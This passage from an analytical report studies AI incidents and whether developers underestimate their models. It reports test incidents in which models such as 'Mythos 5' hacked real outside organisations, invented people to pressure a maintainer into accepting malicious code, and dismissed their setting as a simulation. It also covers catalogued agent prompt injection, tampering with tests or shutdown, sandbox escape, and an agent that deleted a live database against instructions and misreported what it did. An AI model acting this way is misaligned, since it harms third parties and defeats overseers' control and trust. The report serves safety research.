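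These experiments have weaknesses. The replays began partway through an attack, so the models may have just been continuing what was already in the transcript, and Anthropic relied on language models to grade most of the results. Anthropic is more confident in comparisons between conditions than in any single percentage. The comparisons are good evidence that Mythos 5's talk of a simulation doesn't explain its actions, but weaker evidence that the talk was insincere. Anthropic's attempts to read the model's internal activity found only faint hints of insincerity.

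### Recreating the incidents

Anthropic also built an artificial version of the situation, with a simulated internet and a flag that no model could reach by permitted means. An automated auditor ran it 150 times and counted the runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as breaking into an outsider's system or deceiving a person.

| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action |
|---|---|
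| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% |

Anthropic emphasised that its two newest models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did much better than Mythos 5, but they did no better than the older Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Mythos 5 looks like an unusually bad model, and the figures give little support to Anthropic's hope in July that more advanced models respond more appropriately.

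The 82% is not the chance that Mythos 5 would attack a real organisation. The auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so it probably found more of it than a fixed test would have. In every harmful run, the model had also described at least part of its surroundings as fake, and in these tests it was right. But a low score doesn't guarantee safety, since Opus 4.7 scored 22% and had attacked a real company in four separate runs.

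### The UK's and Meta's test incidents

Two more organisations reported similar events within a week of Anthropic's first review. On 4 August, UK AISI's *Incident Report* disclosed that agents had acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of a hacking exercise. It counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, which makes the incident a near miss, but said the margin was sometimes narrow.

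AISI had given the agents internet access so they could download tools. It had accepted the risk with earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". It also hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed to be told.

In October, AISI published its own study of the models' conduct, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The study recreated the exercise and found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would hurt real people. Other companies' models showed similar but less pronounced results. The study gives Anthropic's September verdict some outside support, although it concerns a different test.

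Meta disclosed the breach on 5 August. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributed it to a configuration error, and Meta blamed Irregular for the error in a statement that Willison (2026) quoted. Meta told Fortune that it would publish a full retrospective. Like Anthropic's explanation in July, Meta's first explanation included much about the connection but little about why the model used it as it did.

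### One run in 23,500

Anthropic's July figures, six runs out of 141,006, give a rate of about one in 23,500. The later search found seven runs among 481 million transcripts, or about one in 69 million. The rate fell because Anthropic had added a huge number of transcripts in which this kind of accident could hardly have happened, not because the models had become safer.

A useful rate would count only the runs in which a model had an open connection and good reason to use it, such as a target it couldn't reach. Anthropic hasn't published that number, but AISI's exercise suggests how different it could be. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs there, or 21%. AISI counted attempts as well as successful intrusions, so the two rates don't measure quite the same thing, but that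 can't explain most of the difference.

These figures are not rates for deployed systems. The models in the tests were told to attack something and had no filters to stop them. Most users never ask for an attack, and Anthropic says the filters on its public models would have blocked these attacks. Deployed models are also used in many situations that no test has covered, so a rate from testing could be too high for most uses and too low for some.

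### How the change affects a count of causes

Anyone who counts accidents by cause has to decide which explanation to record, and when. The natural label for the cause of the first three incidents changed between July and September, even though nothing about the incidents themselves had changed.

| Date | Anthropic's explanation | Likely entry for the cause |
|---|---|---|
| 30 July | The setup misled the models | Human error or malfunction |
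| 31 August | Poor security, plus two faults in the models | Several causes |
| 9 September | A setup error exposed misaligned behaviour | Misalignment, with human error contributing |

Under MIT's classification, the responsible entity would be a human based on the July account, while the September account would justify choosing the AI. Neither account mentions underestimation, although it may have played a part in both.

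The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* still described the September findings as "a problem in the evaluation supply chain", because all four incidents happened in environments from one supplier. That reading is reasonable if the aim is to prevent the next accident with little effort, since Anthropic itself believes that none of the incidents would have happened in a properly sealed environment. But the September verdict is more useful for predicting how a model will behave the next time an environment isn't properly sealed.

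Database entries also depend on what is public when someone writes them. A day after Meta's announcement, an OECD monitor labelled the Meta breach as involving the "use and malfunction" of an AI system. If Anthropic had done no further work after July, its incidents would probably have kept a similar label permanently. Few developers have the transcripts, staff and inclination to spend another six weeks investigating their own models.

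### Little underestimated skill

The three-question test is easy to apply to the models' skill. There is no sign that Anthropic underestimated its models' hacking skill. It had held back Mythos Preview from general release in April partly because of that skill. In June, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on software tasks before its release and judged it a roughly on-trend improvement, though the tasks were too easy to find the limit of its ability. The harm also didn't depend on exceptional ability, since basic techniques were enough. Anthropic would probably have used the same setup even if it had rated the models' skill higher, because it thought the environment couldn't reach the internet.

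Its mistake about the connection concerned a safeguard. In the simple model of underestimation, B may have been about right, but the safeguard meant to contain a system of that level was missing.

The answers are different for questions about the models' willingness to continue. Anthropic knew of the tendency because it had already described milder biased reasoning and recklessness, but its checks before release gave no warning of anything this severe. It had never tested the models on a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality.

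A decision Anthropic made while training Mythos 5 is better evidence of what it believed. Anthropic trained two versions of the model. One practised on tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason, and was rewarded only for accepting failure. The other skipped these tasks. In tests at the time, the second version behaved slightly worse, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Staff found the second version much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now calls leaving out those tasks a mistake. When it later trained a copy of the model on a wider range of them, the copy's average score for biased reasoning fell from about 4.1 to 2.8 on a ten-point scale.

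Anthropic probably underestimated how far Mythos 5 would go. If the model had stopped at the first sign of a real company, it would have done little damage. A better estimate would probably have changed the choice of version, and perhaps the instructions too, since Anthropic now states which systems are in scope and requires monitoring during each run. The evidence all comes from Anthropic's account after the event, which covers Mythos 5 much better than the older models.

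### Whether propensity belongs under capability

One could call this capability underestimation, because willingness and ability are not entirely separate. Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions, most of them to try to get an account that would let it publish the package. A model that gave up at the first obstacle would never have published anything, and a tester would have concluded that it couldn't. Persistence is part of what makes a long attack possible. The combination of an impossible task and an open connection could also count as a circumstance that brings out a capability.

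A model's ability and its tendency to misbehave can move in opposite directions, so one estimate can't cover both. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as the most capable of the models it compared, yet Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions far less often than Mythos 5. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* describes testing for misbehaviour as much harder than testing for ability. A single success is enough to prove an ability, but a tendency depends on the situation. Mythos 5 did severe harm in 82% of runs in one scenario, but it did none in a simplified copy of the Hugging Face attack, where it never attacked.

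The two kinds of mistake also need different remedies. More training on impossible tasks probably would have made Mythos 5 more likely to stop, but better capability testing wouldn't have. Grouping the two together would make capability underestimation look more common than it is and suggest the wrong fix for many cases.

Anthropic's incidents therefore count as cases where testers underestimated the models' propensity, or what they were willing to do, and a setup error let the models act on it. AISI's case is more mixed, because the institute admitted that it had failed to keep up with the models' growing abilities and had also trusted them to leave outsiders alone. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) concludes that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. Testers who follow that rule no longer have to guess what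 a model is willing to do, but they still have to judge what it can do to make the environment strong enough.

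## How often incident databases show underestimation

The incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute are unusually well documented, which makes them a poor guide to how common their causes are. Incident databases cover far more events in much less detail. None includes a count of incidents caused by underestimation, but several research teams have sorted incidents by cause, and their categories put rough limits on how often underestimation could have contributed.

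### How the databases collect and label events

The AI Incident Database (AIID), a nonprofit project launched in 2020, takes submissions from the public, mostly news articles, which its editors review. It accepts alleged harms and near misses. When Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) downloaded it in March 2025 for *From Incidents to Insights*, it held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports about them. The other main collection, the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, gathers news stories automatically, so it picks up more stories but also more duplicates.

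An AIID entry names the system's developer, the organisation that deployed it and the people it allegedly harmed. Researchers can add labels from several classification schemes. One describes the type of harm. Another describes the system's goal, technology and technical cause of failure, with each label marked "known" or "potential". According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, nobody has applied any of these schemes to the whole database.

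Incident databases have no standard label for what the developer believed beforehand. Their classification schemes describe what a system did and whom it harmed, which a news article can usually report. Journalists seldom see a company's test results or safety plans, and companies seldom volunteer them. AIID's editors began tagging public responses from developers and deployers in 2023, and Richards and colleagues found one for only 48 of the 962 incidents, or 5%. A response counts even if it only acknowledges the incident, so these responses may not reveal what the company had expected.

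Better forms won't show how often developers underestimate their systems unless they record what the developers thought those systems could do. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* proposes a detailed reporting template with fields for known limitations, existing safeguards and suspected causes, including organisational ones, but no field for what the developer believed or where anyone had written it down. Governments that make incident reports mandatory could add one.

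### Three counts of causes

*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, sorts incidents into six mechanisms of harm. Hoffmann derived the mechanisms from more than 200 AIID incidents and then checked them on a new random sample of 200. Three are intentional: harm by design, misuse, and attacks on AI systems. The other three are AI failures (errors, malfunctions and bias), failures of human oversight, and "integration harm", in which a working system does damage because it doesn't suit its setting.

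AI failures were the largest group, with 89 of the 200 incidents. In another 48, Hoffmann could not tell whether someone had misused an ordinary system or built a harmful one. An incident could have several mechanisms, so the counts don't add up to 200. Hoffmann wrote that outsiders generally don't know enough about internal decisions to tell honest surprise from negligence, and treated doubtful cases as unintentional.

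*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) covers 499 incidents from AIID and a similar collection, all involving systems that produce text, images, audio or video. Two of the researchers coded by hand what harm occurred, who suffered it and how it came about. Malicious use was the most common cause, with 198 incidents (40%), many of them involving deepfakes. The code closest to underestimation, "unanticipated use", applied to 6 incidents in which developers failed to foresee a plausible use of their system. In three more, developers had been unclear about what their system could or couldn't do.

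Those numbers are small partly because news stories don't usually show what developers expected of their systems. A reader can see that someone made a fake video of a politician, but not whether the developer of the video software had thought it good enough to fool anyone.

In *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026) studied whether workplace accidents happen because AI systems differ from what workers need. They used a language model to pick out 286 workplace incidents from the 1,256 in AIID. They could match 214 of these to particular tasks, such as legal research, and compared how the system had behaved with what workers said they wanted for that task. The comparison used twelve pairs of traits, such as practical or imaginative. The model classified a mismatch as a contributing cause of the harm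 in 179 incidents.

The paper's headline figure of about 84% covers only the 214 incidents that the researchers could match, of which 179 showed a mismatch. Those 179 make up 63% of all 286 workplace incidents. The method also gave each incident twelve chances to show a mismatch, which makes a high figure likely. The most common mismatch, in 59% of the affected tasks, was a "basic" system where workers needed a precise one.

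The researchers attribute most of the mismatches to developers, but the share is uncertain. They report 73.6% in the text, while their counts (293 of 378 tasks) give 77.5%. They also inferred what developers wanted by surveying 197 American developers, not the people who built the systems in the incidents. None of the twelve pairs describes a system that could do more than its makers thought, so the study could not detect underestimation.

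### Agent incidents with and without an attacker

ROGUE-AI, a newer catalogue, concentrates on agents, which can delete files or send payments as well as produce text. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026, *Replication of Agentic Security Events*) used AI agents to find 253 incidents reported between January 2025 and October 2026 and check them against the most detailed source available. They kept 199 in which an action chosen by the agent had caused harm or served an attacker. Two language models assigned a root cause to each incident, and a third resolved their disagreements.

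| Root cause | What the agent did | All 199 incidents | The 72 with real-world harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted instruction | Followed instructions hidden in a web page, email or other outside text | 82 | 2 |
| Unchecked authority | Took a drastic action without the confirmation or limit a human process would require | 27 | 21 |
| Goal overreach | Left its assigned scope, tampered with tests or shutdown, or escaped a sandbox | 27 | 10 |
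| Wrong target | Acted on the wrong database, path, recipient or amount | 25 | 23 |
| Instruction disregard | Broke an explicit rule from its user | 8 | 7 |
| Other causes | Mostly used a malicious tool or software package | 30 | 9 |

Incidents without an attacker rose from 13 of 63 in 2025 (21%) to 77 of 136 in the first ten months of 2026 (57%). At that pace, 2026 would end with about 92, seven times the 2025 total. Incidents with an attacker rose much less, from 50 to 59.

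The percentages depend heavily on what the catalogue includes. It leaves out incidents in which an agent's owner meant to do harm, so most ordinary misuse is missing. It also includes 89 attacks that researchers demonstrated on real products, nearly all of which had an attacker by design. Of the 72 incidents that caused real-world harm, 62 (86%) had no attacker. In the Agent Incident Registry, another catalogue that Wang and colleagues describe, only 92 of 487 records (19%) are safety failures without an adversary.

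AI companies' disclosures of their own test accidents in summer 2026 explain only part of the rise. The catalogue has 30 incidents from developers' test environments. Even if all 30 belonged to 2026 and none had an attacker, removing them would leave 106 incidents for that year, 47 of them (44%) without an attacker, which is still twice the share for 2025.

Incidents labeled "unchecked authority" aren't necessarily cases of underestimation, because the label's definition doesn't refer to anyone's beliefs. The labelers used it only when no other cause fitted, for agents that did roughly what someone had asked but took a step that a person would have had to clear first. The missing check reflects underestimation only if the operator omitted it because the agent seemed incapable of such a step. The operator may instead have thought the agent reliable enough to take the step, or nobody may have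 thought about it.

"Goal overreach" describes what a system did, so it mixes what the system is able to do with what it tends to do. Of the 27 incidents, 21 happened in developers' test environments and 6 elsewhere. Ten of the 27 caused real-world harm, so at least 4 of those must have started as tests, as the Hugging Face break-in did.

### An estimate of the share

A rough lower bound on how many incidents could involve underestimation includes only those with evidence of what the developer believed beforehand. In the ROGUE-AI catalogue, the best candidate is the Hugging Face break-in, where OpenAI's choice of controls implies that it expected its agents to be less capable. That gives 1 of 199 incidents, or 0.5%. If the evidence had to be a dated, written estimate by the developer, the count would be zero.

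The upper bound includes every category that could hide an underestimate. For the agents, these are unchecked authority (27), goal overreach (27) and failure escalation (2), in which an agent's attempt to recover from an error makes matters worse:

(27 + 27 + 2) / 199 = 56 / 199 ≈ 28%

For the 499 generative AI incidents, the relevant codes are unanticipated use (6), unclear capabilities (3) and failures of safety guardrails (13). Some incidents may have more than one of these codes, so their sum is a maximum:

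(6 + 3 + 13) / 499 = 22 / 499 ≈ 4%

| Collection | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, all agent incidents | 1 of 199 (0.5%) | 56 of 199 (28%) |
| Wang and colleagues, real-world harm only | 1 of 72 (1.4%) | 33 of 72 (46%) |
| Li and colleagues, generative AI | 0 of 499 | 22 of 499 (4%) |

The middle row is based on the assumption that the catalogue counts the Hugging Face break-in as real-world harm and that both cases of failure escalation caused such harm.

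The upper bounds would be higher if they included attacks and misuse, because a developer may also underestimate what an attacker can get out of a system. Adding untrusted instructions, malicious components and manipulation would raise the agent figure to 160 of 199, or 80%. Adding malicious use and adversarial prompting would raise the generative AI figure to at most 239 of 499, or 48%. But when an agent obeys a command hidden in a web page, its developer has usually overestimated its ability to recognise a trick. Misuse is harder to exclude, since the makers of an image generator may not have realised how convincing its fakes could be. If misuse is included, underestimation could have contributed to nearly half of the generative AI incidents.

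For agents, the true share is probably well below 28%. Most actions labelled as unchecked authority take little skill. For example, coding agents posted internal screenshots publicly, which any agent with the right permissions could do. Excluding unchecked authority leaves 29 incidents, or 15%. Many of the 27 cases of goal overreach may also reflect the agent's tendencies more than any unexpected ability, as Anthropic's test incidents did. The labels are uncertain too. When a language model relabelled the 72 real-world incidents without seeing the first labels, it chose the same root cause in only 55.

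### The case that overestimation is more common

In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues argued that public debate assumes AI systems work, when many in use do not. Some attempt tasks that no system could do, others have engineering faults, and sellers often overstate what their products can do. The paper drew on 283 reported incidents, and Li and colleagues later used its list of failures as the starting point for their own. If the paper is right, the typical accident comes from trusting a system too much.

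Hoffmann reads the 89 AI failures, the largest category, as a sign that organisations keep using AI for purposes it can't yet reliably serve. In one case, an American testing organisation used voice recognition to find people who had sat an English exam for someone else. The software flagged 97% of the recordings as suspicious. Human reviewers still ruled more than half of the flagged tests invalid, and the British government cancelled thousands of visas as a result. Such failures can come from overestimating AI, but an organisation may also know that its system makes mistakes and use it anyway.

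The best-known agent accident of 2025 follows the same pattern. In July, Replit's coding agent deleted the live database of SaaStr, a business community for software companies. This happened during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software, and the user had repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without permission. The agent also misreported what it had done. Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion.

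Underestimation explains very little of the Replit incident, because deleting data takes no unusual skill. If Replit had thought the agent less reliable, it might have kept the agent away from live data. One could also say that Replit misjudged the agent's propensities, since the agent broke a rule it was apparently able to follow.

Wang and colleagues tested another explanation, that the agent's development work shared a database with the live site. They built an offline copy in which a user asks for a bug fix and the program's tests overwrite the live records. Agents built on five current models destroyed the records in about half the runs. In a second copy, where the tests used a temporary database, none of 15 runs did damage. So an agent could cause this kind of loss just by checking its work, without recognising that it was breaking the freeze. The result can't show what happened inside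 Replit, because the researchers had to fill gaps in the public reports. Two of the models did no harm in six runs inside the commercial coding tools Codex CLI and Claude Code, where they asked for permission first.

The other replications suggest ordinary inattention is common. ROGUE-AI includes 108 of them, covering 96 incidents, and the five models repeated the reported harm in 18% to 33% of runs. In 164 harmful runs by two of the models, the agent never named the danger in its own text before acting. When the researchers added a warning that stated both the danger and its consequence, harm fell for all five models, including to 1 run in 40 with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

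Older and weaker models provide the strongest evidence against hidden ability. The five current models avoided the harm in 51 of the replications, but weaker models repeated it in 23 of those 51 with the same set-up. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, repeated an accident in which an agent had given away about $441,000 in cryptocurrency. An accident fails the second of the three questions about underestimation if a weak model can cause it.

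Overestimation probably causes more agent accidents than underestimation does. Of the 72 incidents with real-world harm, 30 involved an agent that acted on the wrong target or broke an explicit rule, which usually means that someone trusted it to do better. Underestimation was a probable cause of one of the 72 and a possible cause of at most 33. The imbalance is similar for generative AI, where 56 incidents involved hallucination (stating falsehoods as facts) and at most 22, excluding misuse, might have involved underestimation.

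### Whether more capable systems do more harm

Hoffmann concluded in 2025 that the risk of harm correlated "only weakly" with a model's capabilities, but based this on examples rather than a calculated correlation. Many of the incidents involved simple, single-purpose systems, such as a scheduling program that gave Starbucks staff unpredictable hours. These incidents show that weak systems can do harm, but not how the risk changes as systems become more capable. Measuring that change would require a capability score for each system and a record of how much people used it.

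The 2026 replications support Hoffmann for ordinary accidents. Wang and colleagues found that differences between the replicated situations explained 75% of the variation in harm, while differences between models explained only 2%. A newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, caused harm in 12% of runs on 63 of the replications, compared with 15% to 35% for the five earlier models. More capable models may well cause fewer accidents that come from missing an obvious danger.

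The 2% figure is weak evidence about sandbox escapes, such as the one in the Hugging Face break-in. The replications could reproduce only the first step of that break-in, in which agents with impossible tasks ask one another for help, because the escape itself depended on flaws in OpenAI's own systems. The escape also required ability that OpenAI's agents had lacked in early May, and the five models that Wang and colleagues compared did not include the most powerful ones.

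Greater capability can also increase the number of accidents indirectly, because people give better agents more permissions and more work. An agent that causes half as many accidents per task but does ten times as many tasks will cause five times as many accidents.

### What the counts miss

Press coverage shapes all of these numbers. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) points out that databases built on news favour sudden, dramatic events reported in English over slow or widespread harm. Stories can also get the cause wrong. According to one headline, an AI agent deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and attributed the deletion to human error. When Wang and colleagues checked their 253 incidents, they corrected 76 records and found that the sources contradicted another 2.

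A rise in reports may reflect more harm per use, more use or more attention from journalists. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD monitor for American cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 8 entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and stories that combined several events, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

They then roughly estimated the scale of the problem from usage figures and OpenAI's own data, assuming that other chatbots behave like ChatGPT. Harmful conversations rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million, while all conversations in which users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm rose from about 4 million to 12 million. The harmful share therefore fell from 60% to 33%. These estimates show how a database can record a steep rise in incidents while systems become safer per use, and how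 few harmful conversations ever reach a database.

Many events also stay inside companies. The public knows about accidents in AI developers' tests mainly because the developers chose to publish them. Even a published cause can change, as it did when Anthropic revised its verdict on its own incidents. Bug reports give some idea of what the press misses. Wang and colleagues report that another team found 547 safety failures in 16,586 public bug reports about AI coding tools, while the ROGUE-AI catalogue has 67 incidents with coding agents from all sources.

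Incident databases probably make underestimation look rarer than it is, because a developer that finds an unexpected ability during testing and strengthens its safeguards in time has no accident to report. Many such cases would belong in a system for recording near misses, but *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* notes that AI has no widely adopted one. News coverage may have the opposite effect, since an agent that escapes from its developer is more newsworthy than one that miscalculates an invoice.

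A count also gives every incident the same weight. If 99 accidents cost $1,000 each and one costs $10 million, the large accident makes up 1% of the count but 99% of the cost. Similarly, if underestimation mostly causes rare, severe accidents, it could cause only 1% of accidents and still do more harm than all other causes combined. The databases contain too few severe accidents of any kind, and record their costs too inconsistently, to show whether it does.

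### What developers wrote down beforehand

A developer's documents could supply the missing evidence about earlier beliefs. Many developers publish a model card, a short description of a model that may include a section on its risks. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) extracted 37,401 mentions of risk from 64,116 model cards with such sections and reduced them to 2,863 distinct entries. It compared these with the risks that researchers discuss, taken from MIT's repository, and with the harms recorded in AIID.

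Developers wrote mostly about technical problems such as bias, while researchers paid more attention to effects on society. Both groups said little about fraud and manipulation, which are common among real incidents. This fits the finding by Li and colleagues that malicious use is the largest cause of generative AI incidents.

The gap is only weak evidence of underestimation. A developer who doesn't mention fraud may not have realised that the model could imitate a real person's voice, or may have known this but not thought about criminals. Only in the first case did the developer underestimate the model. Some developers may also leave out risks that would make their model look bad. And the study compares totals, so it can't show whether the developer of a particular model missed the harm it later caused. Matching each incident to the model card published before it would come much closer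 to answering the first of the three questions.

Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025), in *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, interviewed 16 people who build software on top of existing AI models, surveyed another 86 and compared their concerns with 874 AIID incidents. Awareness of the general risks was high, but developers often took inadequate precautions, especially when choosing a model. Some of them may never have estimated what their chosen model could do, so an accident with one of their products would look more like neglect than underestimation.

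## How far experts' forecasts of AI capability have been wrong

Incident databases seldom show what anyone believed before an accident, but a forecast records the probability someone gave before the outcome was known, so it can't be revised in hindsight. Most people who publish AI forecasts aren't responsible for safeguarding a system themselves, but developers use similar predictions to plan the safeguards that take longest to build.

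### Scoring a forecast

A forecaster is well calibrated if the things they call 10% likely happen about 10% of the time, the things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, and so on. But well-calibrated forecasts aren't always useful. If it rains on a third of the days in a town, a forecaster who says 33% every morning is well calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

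The Brier score, named after the meteorologist who proposed it in 1950, rewards both calibration and the willingness to commit to an answer. For N yes-or-no questions it is

(1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible score, and someone who says 50% to everything gets 0.25. Forecasters can't expect to gain by exaggerating. If someone believes that the chance is q but reports p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest when p equals q.

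### The 2022 tournament

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a prediction tournament with 169 participants. Some were specialists in fields such as AI, climate or nuclear weapons, and the others were superforecasters, people with unusually good records in earlier forecasting contests. One of the 172 questions was when an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians.

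AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had given this a probability of 2.3% and AI experts 8.6%. Their Brier scores on the question were therefore

(0.023 − 1)² ≈ 0.955 for the superforecasters

(0.086 − 1)² ≈ 0.835 for the AI experts

Both groups would have scored far better by giving AI a 50% chance of winning gold. The experts put the chance at 8.6%, nearly four times the other group's 2.3%, but the scores make the two forecasts look closer than that. If no AI had won gold, the experts would have scored 0.007 and the other group 0.0005, and hardly anyone would have noticed the difference. Yet a difference like that between forecasts could matter a great deal to a developer. If an accident would cost $100 million and a safeguard that prevents it costs $5 million,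 the safeguard is worth buying when the chance of the accident is 8.6%, but not when it is 2.3%.

One miss proves little about calibration, because an event with a probability of 2.3% should happen about one time in 43. But models also did better than expected on three benchmarks: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). The Brier scores below treat each result as a yes-or-no event and use the probability each group gave it.

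| Result | Superforecasters | Brier score | AI experts | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 0.955 | 8.6% | 0.835 |
| MATH | 9.3% | 0.823 | 21.4% | 0.618 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 0.861 | 25.0% | 0.563 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 0.638 | 43.5% | 0.319 |
| Average | 9.7% | 0.819 | 24.6% | 0.584 |

The four results weren't independent, because anyone who underestimated the general pace of AI would have missed all of them. The four misses may therefore reflect a single mistake. If the results had been independent, the chance of all four happening would have been about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' estimates and 1 in 500 by the experts'.

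The same forecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies. The median superforecaster predicted that green hydrogen would cost $4.50 a kilogram by 2024 and the median expert predicted $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines did. On the 38 questions settled so far, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. Short-term accuracy was almost uncorrelated with forecasters' views on long-term dangers, so we can't use the AI results to judge whose estimate of the risk of catastrophe to trust.

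### Forecasts one year ahead

Around the end of 2024, AI Digest, a newsletter and website, collected predictions from 421 people about what would happen in AI by the end of 2025. They were mostly early in their careers and expected fast progress. Half thought that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Epoch AI compared the median forecasts with what happened.

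| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks, where 1 is the human baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

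These forecasters did much better than the tournament's participants, as expected given their shorter horizon and more bullish views. But their worst benchmark forecast was for hacking, the ability that mattered most in the test accidents of 2026. Some had assumed that the tasks would stay hard. Others thought that models might do well but that companies wouldn't publish the results, since a high score would invite scrutiny. Outsiders' forecasts of benchmark scores therefore depend on what they expect developers to publish as well as what they expect models to be able to do.

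The forecasters also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons from medium to high in 2025. OpenAI did raise it, so the forecast's Brier score was 0.49. This is weaker evidence than the Cybench result that forecasters underestimated AI capability, because a company's risk rating depends on how cautious it wants to be as well as on what it has measured.

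### A virology test passed years early

The clearest example of experts expecting a dangerous-looking ability much later than it arrived comes from biology. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters when AI would match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The median answer was some time after 2030. When its researchers and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gave the test to five teams of virologists, they found that OpenAI's o3 had already matched the best team by April 2025. That was within months of the survey and more than five years earlier than the median forecast.

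The median expert had put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that killed more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, or at 1.5% if AI matched the virologists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that most of the experts expected the abilities in the survey to arrive between 2030 and 2040, and that a second one had probably arrived already.

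By their own conditional forecast, the experts should have raised their estimate of the risk fivefold in spring 2025. They could also have decided that the test was a poorer guide to danger than they had thought. It is harder to call a result alarming once it has arrived and little seems to have changed than when it seems ten years away. When the institute later asked 77 other forecasters, many of them biosecurity experts or virologists, about a similar outbreak in 2028, the median answer was again 0.3%. The two groups and the wording differed, so this doesn't prove that anyone dropped the conditional forecast, but the early test result clearly hadn't persuaded everyone that the risk had risen.

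### What the models did for novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a trial in the summer of 2025 that measured something much closer to the feared effect. In the trial, 153 people with hardly any laboratory experience worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Participants were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. One of those models was o3, which could already match expert virologists on written tests.

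AI made no significant difference to how many people completed all three core tasks in the wet-lab study. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed them, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues had collected forecasts from 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Nearly all of these forecasters expected AI to help more than it did.

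| Median expected to finish the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| The trial's own planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists did worst, but only in predicting how many novices would succeed at all, which they greatly overestimated. They expected AI to improve the success rate by only a third, whereas the superforecasters expected it to double. Hong and colleagues pooled the evidence from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The virologists may therefore have mainly misjudged what beginners could do, while the superforecasters may have mainly misjudged how much AI would help them.

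The trial could have missed a real benefit from AI, because so few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with AI got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and more of them managed to grow cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%, a difference just short of statistical significance). The models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials, and beginners couldn't tell. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case, because it is weak evidence about newer models, better tools or users with some training.

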